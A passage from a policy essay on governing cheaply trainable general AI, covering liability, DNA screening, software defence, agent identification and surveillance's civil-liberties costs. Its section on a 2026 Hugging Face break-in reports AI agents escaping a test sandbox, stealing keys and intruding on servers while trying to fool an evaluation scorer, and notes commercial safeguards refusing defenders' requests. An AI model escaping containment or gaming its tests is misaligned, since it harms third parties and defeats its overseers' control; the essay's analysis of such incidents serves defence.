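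If he is right, the new Product Liability Directive would not apply, because no one would have put a product on the market. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on sale. Illinois law comes closer to covering this case, because it requires developers to report the risks of using a model internally. A legislature could copy that duty and apply it to every company above a certain size, whatever its training compute. This would help if the algorithm came from a large company, but not if it came from an unknown group.

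Negligence and strict liability do not depend on a sale. If an AI escaped from a laboratory and shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the laboratory. But a court case takes years, and Weil concedes that if AI advanced very fast, early cases would come too late to change anyone's behaviour. He therefore wants legislatures to announce the rules in advance. No lawsuit would follow if an AI took control or killed everyone, which is the outcome Byrnes fears most.

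These rules would work much better if Greenblatt's forecast were right. If the first general AI of a new kind needed a huge cluster, its makers would have investors to repay and would probably sell access as soon as they could.

### Who would still obey

Rules and liability would affect different users of low-compute general AI very unevenly:

| Who has the AI | What might restrain them | Main weakness |
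|---|---|---|
| Large AI company | Audits, fines, lawsuits | Reasons not to look for dangers |
| Ordinary business using AI | Rules on use, claims by customers and staff | New uses that no list includes |
| Start-up with investors | Compulsory insurance | Few assets of its own |
| Person who publishes a model for free | Fear of personal bankruptcy | Cannot pay for a large disaster |
| Criminal group | Police, if they can identify it | Already breaks harsher laws |
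| Foreign state | Sanctions, agreements | Usually immune in other countries' courts |

Civil liability does little to deter fraudsters and terrorists, who already risk prison. It can still affect them indirectly, because a company that sells access to AI may refuse suspicious customers to avoid being sued. But criminals who could train or download their own system would not need to buy access.

States have mostly exempted themselves from rules on deploying AI. The AI Act does not apply to military or national security uses, and the Illinois law defines "person" to exclude governments. A foreign state may pay compensation under pressure, as Libya did after agreeing in 2003 to pay up to $2.7 billion for the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. That agreement took 15 years and international sanctions, and investigators had been able to trace the bomb to Libyan agents.

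Rules for ordinary businesses that deploy AI may matter more as the method for training general AI spreads. If anyone could train it, millions of employers, banks, clinics and shops would probably use it, many of them carelessly. These businesses have addresses, assets and reputations, so regulators and courts could influence them even after everyone knew the method. That influence would prevent many everyday harms, such as unfair dismissals and wrong diagnoses, but would not stop a determined attacker.

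### Small firms, open release and privacy

These rules restrict civil liberties less than licences for research, registers of experts or inspections of private computers. They do not stop anyone from studying, publishing or travelling, and a company can challenge a fine or a claim in open court. The main danger is that companies will watch their customers more closely. If a developer has to pay when someone misuses its AI, its lawyers will want it to read and store what people ask, and the police might later demand those records.

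A large bank can afford an impact assessment more easily than a firm with five employees, and compulsory insurance might shut out small developers. Exempting companies below a revenue or spending limit avoids this, but it also exempts the small groups that could train general AI on a few chips. A legislature could instead exempt small firms from paperwork but keep them liable for harm. They would be free to experiment, but they might still be unable to pay the damages they owed.

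Liability for openly released models is harder to set fairly. The Product Liability Directive exempts free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business, though a company that builds such software into its own product is responsible for defects in it. Holding the original publisher strictly liable would go further. A professor who gave away a useful model would earn almost nothing from it but could lose her house if somebody misused it, so she might reasonably keep a harmless model to herself.

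The same threat of liability would do less to stop someone from publishing the algorithm for general AI. Publishers can lose no more than they own, whether the release causes $1 million in harm or $10 billion, and they may sincerely believe that everyone should have the algorithm. Liability for publishers would therefore discourage many ordinary releases while doing little to prevent the most dangerous one. It would make more sense to place most of the liability on those who earn money from a model or supply it to someone they have reason to suspect.

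## Protecting the targets of misuse

Liability can make the businesses that deploy AI more careful, but it does not stop an attacker nobody can identify. Even after the algorithm for general AI has spread, governments can make harm more difficult at the point where AI affects the world. A terrorist with an AI adviser still has to obtain DNA to make a virus, and a hacker has to find a flaw in somebody's software.

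*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term adaptation for anything that reduces the harm from an AI ability without changing who has it. The paper compares this to climate policy, which tries both to cut emissions and to prepare for the warming that happens anyway. Adaptation can make people less likely to attempt an attack, make attempts less likely to succeed, or limit the damage afterwards. For attacks on a power grid, this could mean agreements to prosecute hackers across borders, AI tools that block intrusions, and spare equipment with plans for rapid repair.

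*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats adaptation as lowering either the chance that an attack succeeds or the harm if it does. These effects multiply, so several moderate defences can achieve a lot together. As an invented example, suppose there are ten attempts a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. If general AI raised this to 100 attempts with a 30 per cent chance each, the expected damage would be $30 billion a year. Measures that halved the attempts, cut the chance of success to 3 per cent and halved the damage from each successful attack would reduce it to $750 million.

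### How leaders could prepare first

Defenders need time to build all this. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain where the time could come from. In their model, a developer's spending *i* determines its training compute, which in turn determines the performance *p* of its AI:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Over time, a dollar buys more compute and algorithms use that compute better. This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new ability first, including dangerous ones, and have moved further ahead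 by the time others catch up. They could use their better models to repair software before weaker models can attack it.

If everyone has the same algorithms, the length of this lead depends on the ratio between the leader's compute and the follower's. Suppose the leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, Ho's best guess. A group that can use 750 H100s for a month would match the leader's present ability in about 1.7 years, two years sooner than a group with ten H100s. In practice, leaders also spend more each year and keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens the lead. Publishing a model's parameters, however, ends it immediately.

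Low-compute general AI would remove most of this lead. If ten chips were enough from the first day, defenders would have only as long as the discoverer kept the method secret, which could be just months if many other groups were searching. The discoverer might not be one of the leaders, either. Pilz and colleagues assume that compute is one of the main factors in what a model can do, but that assumption would fail if an unknown group succeeded through a better idea. If that group were hostile, defenders might not learn of the method until the group attacked.

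Large companies would still own far more chips once the method was public. Pilz and colleagues expect that these companies could run more copies of a model for defence, even if extra compute no longer made the model better.

### A period in which to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it spreads an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025), she distinguishes rules about the most advanced systems from rules about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. Officials can keep watching the most expensive systems as costs rise, but a fixed ability becomes cheaper until almost anyone can have it. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Eventually officials would have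 to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would therefore use the buffer to prepare society, and would lengthen it by delaying the open release of new abilities and forecasting dangerous ones earlier. One method is to run trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. She thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues that societies have a narrow window to prepare for open-weight models while the threats are still limited.

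She admits that the buffer may be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly made the models already in everyone's hands much better at hacking. Byrnes expects something close to this, and trials on today's language models would not reveal such a jump in advance. Greenblatt thinks the expensive early version would give defenders a year or more. Either way, it makes sense to start with defences that would also help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics, since they would be worth having even if low-compute general AI never came.

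### Screening DNA orders

Companies that sell synthetic DNA to laboratories can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers have done so voluntarily for years. Pilz and colleagues see this screening as a way to limit harm even when the knowledge needed to cause it is widely available.

An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, so voluntary screening by most of the industry gives much less protection than one would expect from its market share. In a test published in 2024, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

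American rules remain incomplete. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen thoroughly. Buyers without federal grants could still use other suppliers. Official guidance on the new duty to screen orders by function was also late as the duty's October start date approached.

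AI also makes screening harder. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. It will need similar updates whenever design tools improve, so someone will have to keep testing it.

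Governments should expect some dangerous orders to get through. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Stockpiles could be ready soonest and would protect people from a pathogen that isn't on any list.

### Securing software and infrastructure

AI can repair software as well as attack it. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 61 per cent, up from 37 and 25 per cent a year earlier. But attackers can use the same tools to find flaws, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that research meant for defence can speed up offence too.

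Installing an existing fix is often the slow step in protecting computers. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw. Two months later, the WannaCry program used that flaw to lock computers in about 150 countries. Many British hospitals had not installed the fix, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. AI that found flaws faster would not have helped those hospitals much unless someone had also updated their computers.

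Toner proposes educating the operators of critical infrastructure about AI-driven attacks and helping them change their practices. Bernardi and colleagues also propose networks for sharing information about threats. Pilz and colleagues see a legal obstacle, because a defensive AI might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person. Granting these would create a new danger, since a mistake by the AI could shut down the service it was protecting.

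### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and datasets, had to defend itself against AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had made the models less likely to refuse. The test computers had no direct internet access, but OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the computers with program packages.

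The agents then uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole passwords and keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). About 700 agents took part. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

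Hugging Face found the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It then closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen keys. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose AI had attacked it.

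OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI also said that day that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but this is true only of its agents' involvement, because Hugging Face had already stopped the attack.

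Hugging Face therefore defended itself before OpenAI knew that anything was wrong, even though OpenAI had the agents' records and controlled the chips they ran on. A regulator watching those chips might have seen only a normal evaluation. The defence only partly succeeded, because the agents reached internal datasets before Hugging Face stopped them. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, whereas a hostile group might have destroyed whatever it reached. A small hospital would also have less expertise to defend itself with than an AI company.

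The safeguards on commercial AI models also blocked Hugging Face's requests for help, because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers, which also meant it did not have to send the stolen keys to an outside provider. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. OpenAI has since admitted the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. Governments could arrange such access in advance for hospitals and utilities, which would matter more if liability gave AI companies another reason to refuse risky requests.

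### Identifying AI agents online

Hugging Face could see what the intruders were doing but not who was running them. Agent identification would make it easier to trace an AI agent to a responsible person or company. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes one version. In the most practical form, an operator signs each of its agent's requests with a secret key and publishes a matching key that any website can use to check the signature. OpenAI already does this for its ChatGPT agent, but operators generally have no legal duty to.

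Criminals would not sign their agents, so websites could allow signed agents and verified people to do more and limit everyone else. Bernardi and colleagues suggest checking that social media users are human as a defence against election manipulation. Under a 2024 proposal for "personhood credentials", a trusted institution would give each person one digital proof of being human, which they could show to a website without revealing their name.

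Identification would work best against operations that need thousands of fake people. It would do little against a single intruder, who could borrow a real person's credential or steal keys, as the agents did at Hugging Face. It is also the least developed of these defences. Existing laws mostly concern disclosure, such as the EU rule that people must be told when they are talking to a machine, and they affect only operators willing to comply.

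### Attacks that outrun defence

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can be enough. They think some attacks, possibly including biological ones, will be cheap to carry out and infeasible to stop. Defenders might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but AI able to attack those systems would probably come first. Superintelligence might also enable new kinds of attack, for example using advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation.

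Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that defence would have to hold in every relevant field, because threats of retaliation cannot deter people such as suicide terrorists. If there were ten fields, and defence had an independent 95 per cent chance of holding in each, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of holding in all of them. Defenders with better AI might still fail. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed.

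This is a strong argument against relying on defence alone, but a weaker one against particular defences. DNA screening, for example, does not depend on finding a cure, because it tries to stop the attacker before anyone falls ill. Barnett and Scher themselves accept that monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological risks at small cost. The likely delay in securing computer systems is a reason to start earlier.

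The argument about superintelligence is harder to answer. Toner says her proposal concerns people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident about adapting to AI that seeks power. Defenders might run superhuman systems of their own, but Pilz and colleagues warn that this would be difficult if nobody could control such systems. If superhuman systems follow the first working version as soon as Byrnes expects, better passwords and DNA checks would not protect people for long.

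Defence against human attackers has an advantage over research licences, registers of experts and intelligence work because it does not require officials to know who has the algorithm. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order from a terrorist group whether the group trained its own AI, downloaded one or used a textbook. Governments can also start strengthening defences before anyone discovers the algorithm. Mandatory DNA screening would be a cheap first step, while power and water companies may need years to replace old control systems.

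## What these measures cost in civil liberties

Most measures against low-compute general AI, other than defending likely targets, require officials to learn a lot about people, such as what they study, who employs them, where they travel or what their computers are doing. Governments can justify some of this, and courts have a method for deciding how much is justified.

### One test for every measure

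Human-rights treaties protect privacy, free expression and free movement, but they let governments limit these rights for reasons such as national security. The European Court of Human Rights and many national courts review such limits in much the same way. They look for a legal basis, meaning a published law clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use it. They consider whether the limit is necessary, meaning that it helps achieve its aim and no milder measure would do as well, and whether it is proportionate, meaning that its benefit justifies the harm to everyone affected. They also look for safeguards against abuse, such as a judge's approval and a way to complain.

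In 2008 the European Court applied this test to a British police database that held fingerprints and DNA from people who had not been convicted. The judges accepted that the database helped solve crimes, but ruled unanimously that keeping innocent people's records indefinitely was disproportionate. A permanent register of AI experts, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong, would face the same objection.

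Governments may suspend some treaty rights in an emergency, but judges can still review their actions. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain began detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Its highest court ruled against the policy in December 2004 by eight votes to one. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, but saw no good reason to lock up only foreigners when some British citizens posed a similar threat. An AI law that singled out researchers by origin, as many scientists felt the China Initiative did, could be challenged on the same grounds.

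A measure that cannot work also fails the test, because it cannot be necessary. A government could not justify a secrecy order on an algorithm that anyone can download, however dangerous it is, because the order would silence people without keeping anything secret. Each measure's weaknesses against a ten-chip project are therefore legal problems as well as practical ones.

| Measure | Legal basis | Necessity | Proportionality | Most useful safeguard |
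|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large data centres | Easy to write, with a clear size limit | Strong for mass deployment, weak for ten chips | Few owners, little personal data | Protection of trade secrets |
| Screening of DNA orders | A clear duty on suppliers | Strong, whoever has the AI | Small delays for laboratories | Appeal against a refused order |
| Duties on businesses that deploy AI | Partly in force | Strong for companies, weak for criminals | Mainly a financial cost | Limits on storing users' requests |
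| Surveillance of a named suspect | In force in most countries | Strong if there is evidence | Severe, but for few people | Judge's warrant |
| Secrecy orders | Weak for private discoveries | Only while few people know | Silences authors and hides mistakes | Judge who sees the evidence |
| Research licences | Hard to define what they cover | Strongest before discovery | Affects a whole field of science | Quick, binding advice |
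| Register of experts | Missing in most countries | Misses unknown discoverers | Harms many innocent careers | Right to see and challenge an entry |
| Bans on leaving the country | Often vague | Weak, since ideas travel by message | Removes a basic freedom | Notice, time limit and appeal |
| Monitoring of home computers | Missing in most countries | Weak against people who avoid it | Exposes the private lives of millions | None that seems sufficient |

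### From data centres to home computers

Rules that cover smaller amounts of computing power intrude more on people like the student who taught a program to learn games from a third of the usual data. If her government registered only large data centres, she would never hear from it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes further and asks states to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. It does not require owners to register every chip, so she could probably still buy a gaming chip without anyone noticing.

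A research licence would require a researcher to describe her ideas to officials before she tested them. If she were on a register of experts, officials might interview her and ask about her next job, even after she stopped doing research. If officials monitored home computers, they could also see her photographs, messages and medical searches. They would have to monitor her neighbours' computers too, because they could not know in advance which computer belonged to a researcher.

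With each of these steps, officials watch more people and collect more information unrelated to AI about each person. Large data centres have relatively few owners. A register of experts might list thousands of people, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. More than a billion personal computers are in use.

Watching people is expensive, which has limited government surveillance, but AI could remove much of that expense. Officers today usually look at security camera footage only after someone reports a crime. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe cameras whose footage an AI analyses continuously. They expect cheaper monitoring to cover more of life and catch smaller offences, until governments approach "perfect enforcement".

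In 2022, Tesla recalled driving software that had learned from human drivers to roll slowly past stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal but which police often overlook. Once software did this, regulators could see every case. Broad rules on AI research would have the same problem. Legislators might write them loosely and trust officials to ignore trivial breaches, but an automated system could report every student who filed a form late.

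### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

In 2019 Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for accepting far more intrusion. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a world where anyone could build a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries.

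Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will eventually make such devastation extremely likely, unless societies change how they are organised. He gives three reasons why the present world is vulnerable. The police cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing a crime, no authority can make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if it killed them.

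He then considers milder remedies. Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and ruinous, and censorship would fail once someone rediscovered the idea. Dissuading potential attackers would achieve little unless it worked on nearly all of them. He guesses that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. If the number needed could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers would lower the chance that there were enough of them by log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4, or about 7.5 percentage points.

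"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" by Nick Bostrom describes policing good enough to stop nearly every attack in preparation. In its illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send the police. Software blurs intimate parts of the body. Encryption would not keep people's messages private, because the cameras would record what they type and what appears on their screens. The tag could also reveal a ten-chip AI project, which would be too small for satellites to find.

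Bostrom calculated that watching the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its economic output if the system cost $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion for eight billion people. The $140 is an assumption about future prices. He thought a drop in ordinary crime might save enough to cover the expense. Since a black ball might come with only hours or days of warning and the system would take years to build, he considered building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He accepted that this could make oppression more likely, because a later government could switch it on.

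Bostrom's argument for mass surveillance applies imperfectly to low-compute general AI, because someone who trained it would still need DNA, money or access to other people's computers to do great harm. Governments could control access to these before resorting to watching everyone. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as better tracking of biological materials and stricter checks on their buyers. His argument is much stronger if the AI could cause a disaster directly from the computer that ran it, as Byrnes fears superintelligence might.

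### Abuse and entrenched power

Bostrom does not say that the benefits of universal surveillance outweigh its dangers. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and only identifies what stability would require if such a technology appeared. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, had described his plan as a cure for every such danger. When a reader raised the same point, its author admitted to loose wording and agreed that Bostrom offers one reason for surveillance, not a final verdict. A government could still cite that reason to justify surveillance and leave out his reservations.

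Critics of Bostrom's proposal worry that its surveillance would be abused, as past surveillance has been. In the 1960s the FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator about 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance tools, some to spy on partners. That is few for a large agency, but it includes only the cases the agency discovered and confirmed.

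Universal surveillance could also keep a bad government in power, because its police could identify opponents before they organised. A worldwide system would be worse, since dissidents would have no country to flee to. Surveillance might even drive angry people to violence. The vulnerable world hypothesis could still be true despite these dangers, so a government has to compare two possible catastrophes whose probabilities are unknown.

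### Ten thousand suspects for ten projects

Surveillance can also do great harm through honest mistakes. Scher and colleagues' range for the number of people with basic AI knowledge includes 10 million. If a government watched that many people and ten of them were running forbidden projects, even an extraordinarily accurate system, one that flagged 99 per cent of the guilty and only 0.1 per cent of the innocent, would flag about 10,000 innocent people along with about ten guilty ones.

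If a system screened ten million people, ten of them guilty, and flagged 99 per cent of the guilty and 0.1 per cent of the innocent, it would flag about ten guilty people and 10,000 innocent ones. Only about one suspect in 1,000 would be guilty. If investigators spent ten working days on each suspect, 500 of them would need a year to check the list, and a ten-chip project could be over in weeks. The system would also have about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of missing at least one of the ten.

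The false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million for a suspect to be as likely guilty as innocent. Bostrom thought that after attackers had ruined a few cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This system would flag a thousand innocent people for every real plotter, and it would do so before any disaster had changed public opinion.

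Watching fewer people improves the result much more cheaply than a better detector would. The figures below keep the 99 per cent detection rate and assume that all ten guilty people belong to the group being watched:

| People watched | Innocent suspects at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | Share of suspects who are guilty | Innocent suspects at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million with basic AI knowledge | 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
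| 70,000 at leading AI conferences | 70 | about 1 in 8 | 700 |
| 5,000 at leading AI companies | 5 | about 2 in 3 | 50 |

But the discoverer might not belong to either of the smaller groups. Watching those groups would then produce a short list of innocent people and miss the project.

A second check would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. An independent check of equal quality would cut the 10,000 innocent suspects to about ten. But both checks might flag a researcher who runs odd experiments at night on her own chips, so more than ten would remain.

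Automated systems also tend to catch the people who are easiest to examine. Bullock and colleagues report that American tax officials use software to audit claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, partly because the returns are simple enough for software to handle. As a result, Black single mothers face a disproportionate number of audits. Software that searched for dangerous AI research would similarly find students who post their code online more easily than a careful team that posts nothing.

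### What surveillance finds and whom it deters

The best public evidence on mass monitoring concerns American telephone records. From 2006, the NSA collected records of a large share of calls in the United States, with approval from a secret court. The records included phone numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what people said. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013.

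The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, examined the programme with access to classified files. In January 2014 it reported finding no case in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the records had perhaps helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group. He had not planned an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the five members concluded that the programme lacked a legal basis and should end.

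According to the report, such searches also spread quickly. Analysts could start from a suspicious number and follow its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those people. If each person had 75 new contacts, a single search would reach more than 420,000 telephone numbers.

In July 2014 the same board judged a different programme, which collected the messages of selected foreigners abroad, to be valuable. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on it. The programme also collected many Americans' messages, which the board partly criticised. The two reports support monitoring that starts from a particular suspect, but they do not prove that mass monitoring would fail against AI projects, where agencies would look for other kinds of evidence.

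Surveillance also affects people who are never accused of anything. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jon Penney examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He chose the subjects from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Using 32 months of data starting in January 2012, he compared the level and trend of views before and after Snowden's disclosures.

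Views had been rising, but they fell by about 20 per cent after June 2013 and then kept declining. Views of a comparison group of articles about American security agencies fell much less. An earlier study of Google searches by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller drop, of about 5 per cent, for sensitive terms.

Penney's method cannot rule out other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably sent more readers to articles about terrorism, so some decline was likely anyway. But the comparison group and the lasting change in trend make it plausible that fear contributed. Reading an encyclopedia was legal, and nobody had threatened the readers. Researchers who thought officials were watching for interest in general learning algorithms might avoid the subject, including the work on AI's drives and goals that Byrnes wants done first.

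### Who would hold the power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse parts of their draft agreement, such as the tracking of researchers, but argue that continuing without one is much more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. They think a private company, perhaps working with a government, would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and that perhaps one to ten people would control it. If the system obeyed those people, they might gain economic and military power that nobody could challenge.

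Other researchers share part of this fear. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, warns that a government or company could command vast numbers of completely obedient AI workers, according to ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and clerks, who could refuse an order or leak it, as Snowden did. Davidson also thinks AI could help governments respond better to their citizens.

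The point about obedience is an argument against surveillance as well as against unrestrained companies. If AI did the watching, a government could run a system like Bostrom's with few human staff, so fewer people would be in a position to object.

The reply by Scher and colleagues also applies less well to low-compute general AI than to today's industry. If tens of thousands of groups could train a general AI, no group of ten people would control it for long. But whoever discovered the algorithm might have a monopoly for months, and power could still concentrate among the owners of the largest data centres after the algorithm had spread.

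The agreement would also concentrate power in the United States and China, and China already restricts its AI experts' travel. Scher and colleagues cite American surveillance, export controls and nuclear inspections as precedents for the powers they want. These precedents show that governments can obtain such powers, but the telephone programme shows that an established power can still lack a proper legal basis.

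Bullock and colleagues use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for its citizens to control and one too weak to protect them. General AI could push a society out of the corridor on either side, by giving officials unprecedented means of surveillance or by giving private groups so much power that the state could no longer enforce its laws.

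Bullock and colleagues also predict an arms race in which governments use AI to read financial and personal records, while individuals use it to create false identities or complicated transactions that hide what they are doing. A ten-chip project with a capable AI adviser would be well placed to hide. Ordinary people would have less reason to hide, so more surveillance might expose them more than it exposed the project.

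### Safeguards

To get a warrant, officials must convince a judge that they have evidence about a particular person or place. This suits the search for small projects, because an agency needs a name before it can do much. But judges who hear only the government's side are a weak check. Between 1979 and 2012 America's secret surveillance court rejected 11 of roughly 34,000 applications, though it also required changes to some applications. Its judges repeatedly renewed the telephone programme for seven years before one wrote an opinion explaining the programme's legal basis. A court that dealt with AI research would need an independent lawyer to argue against the government and a technical expert who could read the code.

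The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that states may sometimes intercept messages in bulk. In 2021 it set out the safeguards this requires, including approval by a body independent of the government, supervision during the interception, and independent review afterwards. It ruled that Britain's earlier system had violated the right to privacy, partly because a minister had approved the warrants.

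A narrow scope limits how officials may use the information they collect. A law could let inspectors use chip records only to find forbidden AI projects and bar them from passing the records to tax or immigration officials. Without such a rule, other agencies would soon ask for access, because existing data is easy to reuse.

Expiry dates make legislators reconsider a power after the first alarm has passed. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records and left the data with the telephone companies, where the agency could still search it with a court's approval. The new programme cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation. The NSA stopped using it, and the law behind it lapsed in March 2020. The draft agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues want it to last until the danger has passed, and one possible condition for ending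 it is several years of success in alignment research. Member states could still make their domestic surveillance powers expire every few years unless their parliaments renewed them.

Independent review depends on the reviewers keeping their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the oversight board that had criticised the telephone programme, leaving the board with too few members to issue official reports. If a government can dismiss reviewers at will, they may be less able to act when oversight is most needed. To protect an AI oversight body, several institutions, including courts and opposition parties, could choose its members, and its budget could be set for several years at a time.

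Some technical safeguards could protect privacy without relying on anyone's restraint. Bullock and colleagues describe systems that can analyse encrypted data without showing it to anyone, and methods that reveal one fact about a person while hiding the rest. Their proposal for "authorized privacy piercing" would let officials unlock more in specific circumstances defined by law. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before a surveillance system could operate. For example, five institutions could each hold part of a digital key, with any three parts needed to open a record.

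Such methods could work well for data centres, where inspectors need only a few facts. They would help less with home computers. Software could scan a private computer and report only suspected training runs, but it would still have to examine everything on the computer to find them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, investigators would pursue a million innocent owners for every billion computers scanned. The ten-chip team could avoid detection by using a computer without the software.
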